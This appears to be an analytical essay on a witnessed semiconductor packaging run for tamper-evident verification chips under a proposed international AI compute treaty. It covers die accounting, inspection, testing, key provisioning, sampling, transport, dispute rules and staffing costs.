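Suppose the wafer holds 1,250 dies. For a yield, *Construction and characterisation of the DarkSide-20k veto silicon photo-multiplier tiles* (2026) gives a cautious figure. Institutes in the United Kingdom and Poland make these light-detecting tiles for a dark-matter experiment, and with the parts they have, 80% of units must survive all the production steps. A commercial line packaging simple chips should do better. At 80%, the account might look like this:

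| | Dies | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| On the wafer | 1,250 | |
| Fail the wafer test | 90 | Scrap box, still on the tape |
| Break during sawing | 30 | Scrap box, as fragments |
| Used for machine set-up and destructive quality checks | 40 | Scrap box |
| Fail burn-in or final test | 90 | Scrap box, in their packages |
| Finished lot | 1,000 | Joint store |

Both teams balance the account at the end of every shift, so any discrepancy lies within a few hundred movements at most. Broken dies are hard to account for because nobody can read their identities. Weighing the fragments helps a little. A die of this size, ground to 0.2 mm, weighs about 11 milligrams, so the fragments of 30 dies should weigh about a third of a gram. A laboratory balance would show if a few dies were missing, but not whose dies the fragments came from.

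The visitors worry less about a missing die than about an extra one, because an extra die means somebody brought it in. A die that leaves the line before provisioning has no signing key, and its identity is recorded as scrap, so it can't stand in for a listed chip.

The scrap box stays under both sides' seals until the two laboratories have finished their work, in case something in it is needed to settle a dispute. Then the two teams jointly crush the contents.

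### Clearing the line

The inspectors have no radiation to detect, so they have to search by eye and hand in a building that the host has had years to prepare. The teams remove everything that isn't on the tool list, open the machine covers, swap the bins for new transparent ones and seal every door but one. The saw runs under a stream of water that carries away silicon dust and could carry away a die too, so the drain needs a fine filter that both teams can open. Everyone who enters wears overalls without pockets, because a metal detector is unlikely to detect an 11-milligram silicon die.

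A machine might contain a hidden feeder that looks like part of the original equipment. If the plant can offer two machines of each kind, the visitors can choose by lot which one the line will use and then look inside the other. They have an even chance of opening a rigged machine if the host has rigged one of the two, and are certain to open one if it has rigged both. If they miss the feeder, the identity check should still catch any die that it adds.

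### Packaging under both teams' eyes

The DarkSide institutes engrave a QR code on each circuit board and open a database record for it before adding any parts. The same method works on a packaging line, where each carrier base gets its own code. When the machine places a die, both teams record which wafer position went to which base. If a die's identity later turns up in the wrong package, the teams can use these records to see exactly where to look.

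The teams watch the line from four posts: one at sawing and die pick-up, one at bonding, one at closing and burn-in, and one at the test and key stations. Bonding is too fast for them to rely on watching it. At the eleven wires a second that Semiconductor Digest reports, a chip with 60 wires takes less than six seconds. So they X-ray every unit after bonding and again after closing, and compare each image with an agreed reference image. A second die with the same outline would hardly show from above if it sat directly beneath the genuine one, so they also X-ray each unit from the side. During burn-in, both sides put their seals on the oven door.

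The visiting inspectors also have to be watched, because one could pocket a die for study or drop a foreign one into a bin to create a scandal. Guards search everyone on the way in and out, and each side records the room with its own cameras.

After these steps, the remaining risk is mostly that a practised operator handling a tray will swap a chip without being noticed by an inspector in the eleventh hour of a shift. Once the chips have identities, a successful swap also requires a die that can imitate another's PUF, which is much harder than palming a chip.

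### One tester or two

With one shared test machine, workers handle each chip only once. But whoever owned the machine last may have rigged it to pass bad chips or to write something into good ones.

Nuclear inspectors can check a measurement whose workings they can't see by comparing it with a reference. In the protocol that *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) follows, the parties measure a genuine reference object, then measure the candidate under identical conditions that both sides witness, and compare the two using a statistical test they agreed on beforehand. On the packaging line, the teams could keep a tray of reference chips, some of them faulty, and test them at the start and end of each shift. A machine that passes the faulty ones is broken or rigged. But a rigged machine might recognise the reference chips by their identities, so the teams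 should refresh the tray with chips from each day's rejects.

Both teams also need to get the results directly from the machine, not through the host's computers. An optical splitter on its output, like those Cankaya and colleagues use, would give each team its own copy.

If each side tests the chips on its own machine, neither depends on the other's result. But only the first machine can run the full test, because neither side will want the other's machine to be the last that can write to the chip. After that test, the first machine permanently locks the chip, and the second uses only the chip's ordinary functions. The second machine, owned by the visitors, would send known traffic and check the signed record, but it couldn't reach the buried circuit blocks that the first one tested. The host would also want a fuse between the visitors' machine and the chip, because a burst of excess voltage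 could ruin the whole lot.

Two machines will sometimes give different results for sound chips that are close to a limit. If each machine wrongly fails 0.5% of sound chips, about ten in a lot of 1,000 will pass one machine and fail the other (1,000 × 2 × 0.005 × 0.995). Chance alone would produce 20 or more such chips in roughly one lot in 300. The parties could therefore scrap each disputed chip without discussion, and stop to investigate if a lot reaches 20.

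For this lot, the best choice is probably to run the full test on one shared machine and the second test on the visitors' own small machine. Two full-sized machines would cost more and would not solve the order problem.

### Keys first, then the draw

The chips receive their signing keys before the draw. If the draw came straight after final test, no chip sent to a laboratory would ever hold a signing key, but the host would learn which chips were safe from examination just before they reached the provisioning station, and could alter only those.

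The tester has already locked each chip. Each team contributes a secret number to the chip's key and adds the new public key to its own copy of the register, and the teams compare the hashes of the two copies. The provisioning station has no network connection, and the teams check its software the same way they check the test program.

The teams then jointly draw 100 chips at random from the numbered trays. Fifty go to each side's laboratory, and both teams strike those 100 keys from the register. The other 900 chips go back into the joint store. If the host altered only a chip or two, the sample would probably miss them, and the visitors would have only their observation of the run and the identity checks to catch the change.

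### Sealing, transport and receipt

Each team puts its own seal on every tray and on the outer container. Each team then photographs both sets of seals, and the two swap copies and sign them, because a photograph held by only one side proves little in a dispute. Visitors who wanted an excuse to reject the lot could bring seals that crack on their own after a week, so the host should pick the visitors' seals at random from a larger batch and keep a few to study.

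Shipping brings new people into contact with the chips. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* estimates that up to ten parties may gain access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery. The two states should agree that customs officers won't open the container, and two escorts from each side should travel with it. On an aircraft, the escorts can't sit in the hold, so only the seals protect the chips during the flight.

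On arrival, both teams compare the seals with the exchanged photographs before opening anything. They then challenge every chip to verify its identity and signing key, which would take 15 hours for 900 chips at a minute each. They also X-ray 50 chips again and compare the images with those from the plant. To pass all these checks, a substitute chip would need a copy of the signing key, an imitation of the PUF and an interior that looks right under X-ray.

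The chips then stay under joint seal until both laboratories have reported or the agreed time has run out. After that, someone solders them to circuit boards, and the teams have to watch this step too.

### Whose territory

The visitors have most to overcome when the plant is on the host's territory, but there is still a good argument for putting it in the state whose data centres the chips will monitor. To cheat, that state would usually have to blind many chips, and a sample of 50 is good at finding them. If the plant were in the rival state, that state could spy with a single altered chip, which the sample would almost certainly miss. The argument fails for a site with only one or two monitoring devices.

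In a reciprocal treaty, this suggests using two plants, with each state packaging the chips for its own data centres while the other watches. Each side then knows that if it obstructs the other's observers, its own may be obstructed at the other plant. The drawbacks are a second set of machines to learn and a second building to search. Dividing one mixed lot by random draw would avoid the second plant and still deter blinding, but a single spying chip would have an even chance of ending up in the rival's data centre.

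A plant in a neutral state may still be owned by a company from one of the rival states. Penang is in Malaysia, but according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, AMD sold 85% of its two packaging plants in April 2016 to affiliates of the Chinese company Tongfu, whose licence to use AMD's technology covers sites in Penang and Suzhou. A list of approved plants might not satisfy both sides either. The United States published such a list of packaging and test companies for advanced chips in early 2025, but Beijing probably wouldn't accept American approval as a sign of neutrality.

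Neutral people may be easier to find than a neutral plant. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, recommend neutral third-party authorities to help overcome the industry's secrecy. Such an authority could hold the scrap box, referee the rehearsals and take custody of disputed chips, wherever the plant was. The two rivals would still need to watch, because either could bribe or pressure the authority's staff.

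### The test house's secrets

A test house keeps its machine settings, its yields and its other customers' products confidential. The inspectors need to know that die 417 went into package 312. They don't need most of the confidential information, such as the bonding temperature, to confirm this.

Managed access usually means covering whatever the visitors shouldn't see. In Norway, the inspectors worried about what the covers might hide, and a cover on a packaging line could hide a tray of dies. It is better to move secret things out of the room and use standard machines and a package made from public drawings. The die account will reveal the yield, but the yield of an old-fashioned package made for a treaty should have little commercial value. The test program has to stay open, since with a secret program the visitors would learn only that a chip had passed.

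*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities. That makes sense for a data centre, which looks much the same every day. On a packaging line, however, each inspector removed leaves a worker unwatched, and both sides would have to authenticate the cameras that replace the inspector.

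Competent witnesses are a risk to the test house, because people who can spot a wrong bond have generally worked for a packaging company, perhaps a competitor. The host could ask for staff from government laboratories or retired engineers, and bar the witnesses from working for a rival company for some years afterwards.

### When something goes wrong

The parties need to write the rules before the first wafer arrives, while neither knows whom they will favour. A possible set:

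| Event | Immediate response | What happens to the lot |
|---|---|---|
| One side loses sight of some chips | Stop the line and review both sides' recordings | Scrap those chips and continue |
| One side stops the line and gives no reason | Put everything in the joint store | Void it after 72 hours |
| The count is short | Search for up to a day | Continue if one or two dies are missing and every other identity matches; otherwise destroy it |
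| An unlisted die turns up | Seal and photograph it | Destroy it |
| A seal on finished chips is broken | Leave the tray closed until both teams are present | Destroy that tray, or everything if the outer container's seal is broken too |
| A laboratory reports an altered chip | Exchange the images with the other laboratory | Destroy it if neither side can explain the feature within 60 days |

These rules set strict conditions for accepting a lot of chips but don't assign blame when a lot fails. A lot of simple chips is cheap to replace, while accusing a nuclear power is a serious matter. If a lot's fate depended on who was to blame, the teams would argue about blame even after an accident such as a dropped die. Because it doesn't, they can destroy a lot and start another the next week.

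A laboratory report alone isn't strong enough evidence for an accusation, because the laboratory had the chip to itself and could have altered it. If the two sides fear that more chips carry the same change, they can draw another 50 from the store and open them together on neutral ground. If only one chip shows the change, nobody may ever be able to prove who made it.

Destroying lots could also help a host cheat. If it thought the laboratories were about to find something, it could break a seal on purpose to have the evidence crushed. Before destroying any lot, the teams should set aside the suspect chips, 100 others chosen at random, the scrap box and the records, all under both sides' seals.

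False alarms by the laboratories could do more damage than any cheating. If examiners wrongly flag 1% of sound chips and the two laboratories open 100 between them, 63% of good lots will produce at least one flag (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If any flag meant destroying the lot, the parties would have to package nearly three good lots to keep one. At a false-alarm rate of one chip in 1,000, about 10% of good lots would be flagged, which is tolerable. The 60 days in the table give the other laboratory time to explain a flag with a harmless cause, such as a speck of dust, but the parties should measure the false-alarm rate in trials before they sign the rule.

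A state that wants to delay can abuse any of this. The treaty might let each side void one lot a year without explanation and refer any second voided lot to its political commission. A reserve of accepted chips is a more useful protection, because monitoring can then continue while a voided lot delays replacements.

### How many people, for how long

No source gives hourly rates for a small witnessed line, so this estimate is illustrative and uses the few published figures. The bottleneck is checking rather than the machines. About 1,130 dies reach the bonder, and at 60 wires each and eleven wires a second, bonding takes under two hours (1,130 × 60 ÷ 11 = 6,164 seconds). If each unit needs a minute at each of four checks, every check takes about 19 hours, and the four together take 75 hours if none overlap.

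Semiconductor Digest's figure for packaging is two to five days. Take five, and assume that the tests fit into them. Add three days to check the wafers and search the line, and two for the keys, the draw and the sealing. As before, one post with two people around the clock needs eight inspectors working 42 hours a week. Eight specialists per side cover leadership, the test program, seals and records. The plant could also run on day shifts and lock everything away at night:

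| For each side | Around the clock | Day shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Line time | 5 days | 15 working days (120 hours ÷ 8) |
| Whole run | 10 days | 4 weeks |
| Inspectors at four posts | 32 | 8 |
| Guards at the locked store, nights and weekends | Included above | 7 |
| Specialists | 8 | 8 |
| Total people | 40 | 23 |
| Inspector-days | 400 | 644 |

Day shifts need fewer people but about 60% more inspector-days, and they leave the chips in a locked room for 16 hours a night. The epoxy also needs time to cure, and burn-in may run for days, however the shifts are arranged. At an assumed $1,000 per inspector-day for pay, travel and lodging, the round-the-clock run would cost the two sides $800,000 together, or nearly $900 per chip for the 900 delivered. This excludes the plant's own staff, the escorts and the laboratories.

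Larger lots would take much less inspector time per chip, because the search, the seals and the sample would hardly grow. With 10,000 chips, ten times as many, each check that takes one minute per chip would last about eight days instead of one. The whole run would last about 17 days and use 680 inspector-days per side. However, a single unlisted die would then mean rejecting all 10,000 chips.

A witnessed run is a large commitment compared with ordinary inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of chip plants and data centres as deployable now, but labour-intensive. It also cites a four-level scale for auditing AI. The top level, which its developers consider not yet feasible, includes destructive tests of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for active deception. A witnessed run is an attempt at much the same testing and monitoring, but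 in one building for ten days.

### Packages that hold many dies

All of this assumes one die per package. If the parties instead watched the packaging of an AI processor with two processor dies and six memory stacks of nine dies each, each package would contain 56 dies, and a lot of 1,000 packages would contain 56,000.

The test house would place only eight parts on each base, because the memory stacks arrive already assembled. Inspectors there couldn't see what was inside the stacks. They would need a second witnessed run at the memory maker, and a third wherever the silicon layer that joins the parts is made. At 40 people a site, each side would need 120 people for the three sites. Each laboratory's 50 packages would contain 2,800 dies to strip and photograph, most of them from modern generations that published methods can't yet handle.

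Checks on the finished package also get weaker. A thin extra die is much easier to hide among 56 others than under one, and Xi, Khan and colleagues write that X-ray, electron-microscope and terahertz inspection are all difficult to apply to such packages, partly because the samples are so complex.

Scrap also becomes a commercial problem. If 1% of placements fail, about 77 in 1,000 eight-part packages will have at least one bad part (1 − 0.99⁸) and up to seven good ones. The plant can throw rejected simple chips into the box, but here it will want to salvage the expensive parts by opening packages and moving dies, which the inspectors are there to prevent.

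Some proposals would monitor these plants anyway, but mainly to learn how many chips exist and where they go. The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggest monitoring high-bandwidth memory and processor dies as they are made, and then packaging, testing and server assembly. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly argue for tracking AI chips through their narrow supply chain. Inspectors can count finished packages as they leave the plant without following each die through it, and a spying circuit wouldn't affect the count.

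The verification chip should therefore have its own package, with one die in it, and sit next to the AI processor or the network card on the circuit board. That leaves the wires between them exposed, and a host could cut or reroute them after the inspectors leave. The parties would have to protect the board with an enclosure or regular visits, but inspectors can see a wire on a board, whereas they can't see a die in the middle of a stack.
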